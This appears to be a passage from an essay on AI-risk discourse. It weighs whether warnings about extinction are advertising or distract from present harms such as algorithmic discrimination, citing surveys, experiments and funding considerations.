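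The, claim that warnings about AI risk are advertising doesn't explain where they came from. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were making them years before anyone had a chatbot to sell, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. The warnings also don't seem to have made AI popular. Only 9% of Americans in Pew's 2026 survey were more excited than concerned about AI, and Gallup found that just 27% had at least some trust in businesses to use it responsibly. But a warning that scares the public could still attract investors and corporate customers. A company can sincerely believe a warning and also profit from it, so it is more useful to ask what the company gives up. Pausing training, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, costs more money than signing a statement.

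Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction made people less worried about AI's present harms. One of their three experiments hinted at such an effect, with ratings of the impact of present harms falling by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but a larger experiment three weeks later showed no such fall. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the wider evidence and also finds the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms largely unsupported, because attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside such talk.

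Growth in coverage of both present harms and extinction doesn't quite settle whether one distracts from the other. Suppose newspapers published 60 articles on present harms and 40 on extinction one year, then 80 and 120 the next. Coverage of present harms rose by a third, but its share fell from 60% to 40%, and editors might have printed more than 80 such articles without extinction in the news. Readers can worry about both, but legislatures have limited time and research councils have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

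Some political evidence suggests that work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms can help each other. Public First, funded by donors worried about catastrophe, helped elect Manny Rutinel to Congress. He was an architect of Colorado's AI law, which is mainly about a present harm, discrimination by algorithms that make decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. Research grants may be different, since a foundation that spends a dollar on interpretability can't spend it on studying bias. But most of the large safety donors gave because they were worried about catastrophe, and there is little reason to think they would otherwise have spent the same money on bias.
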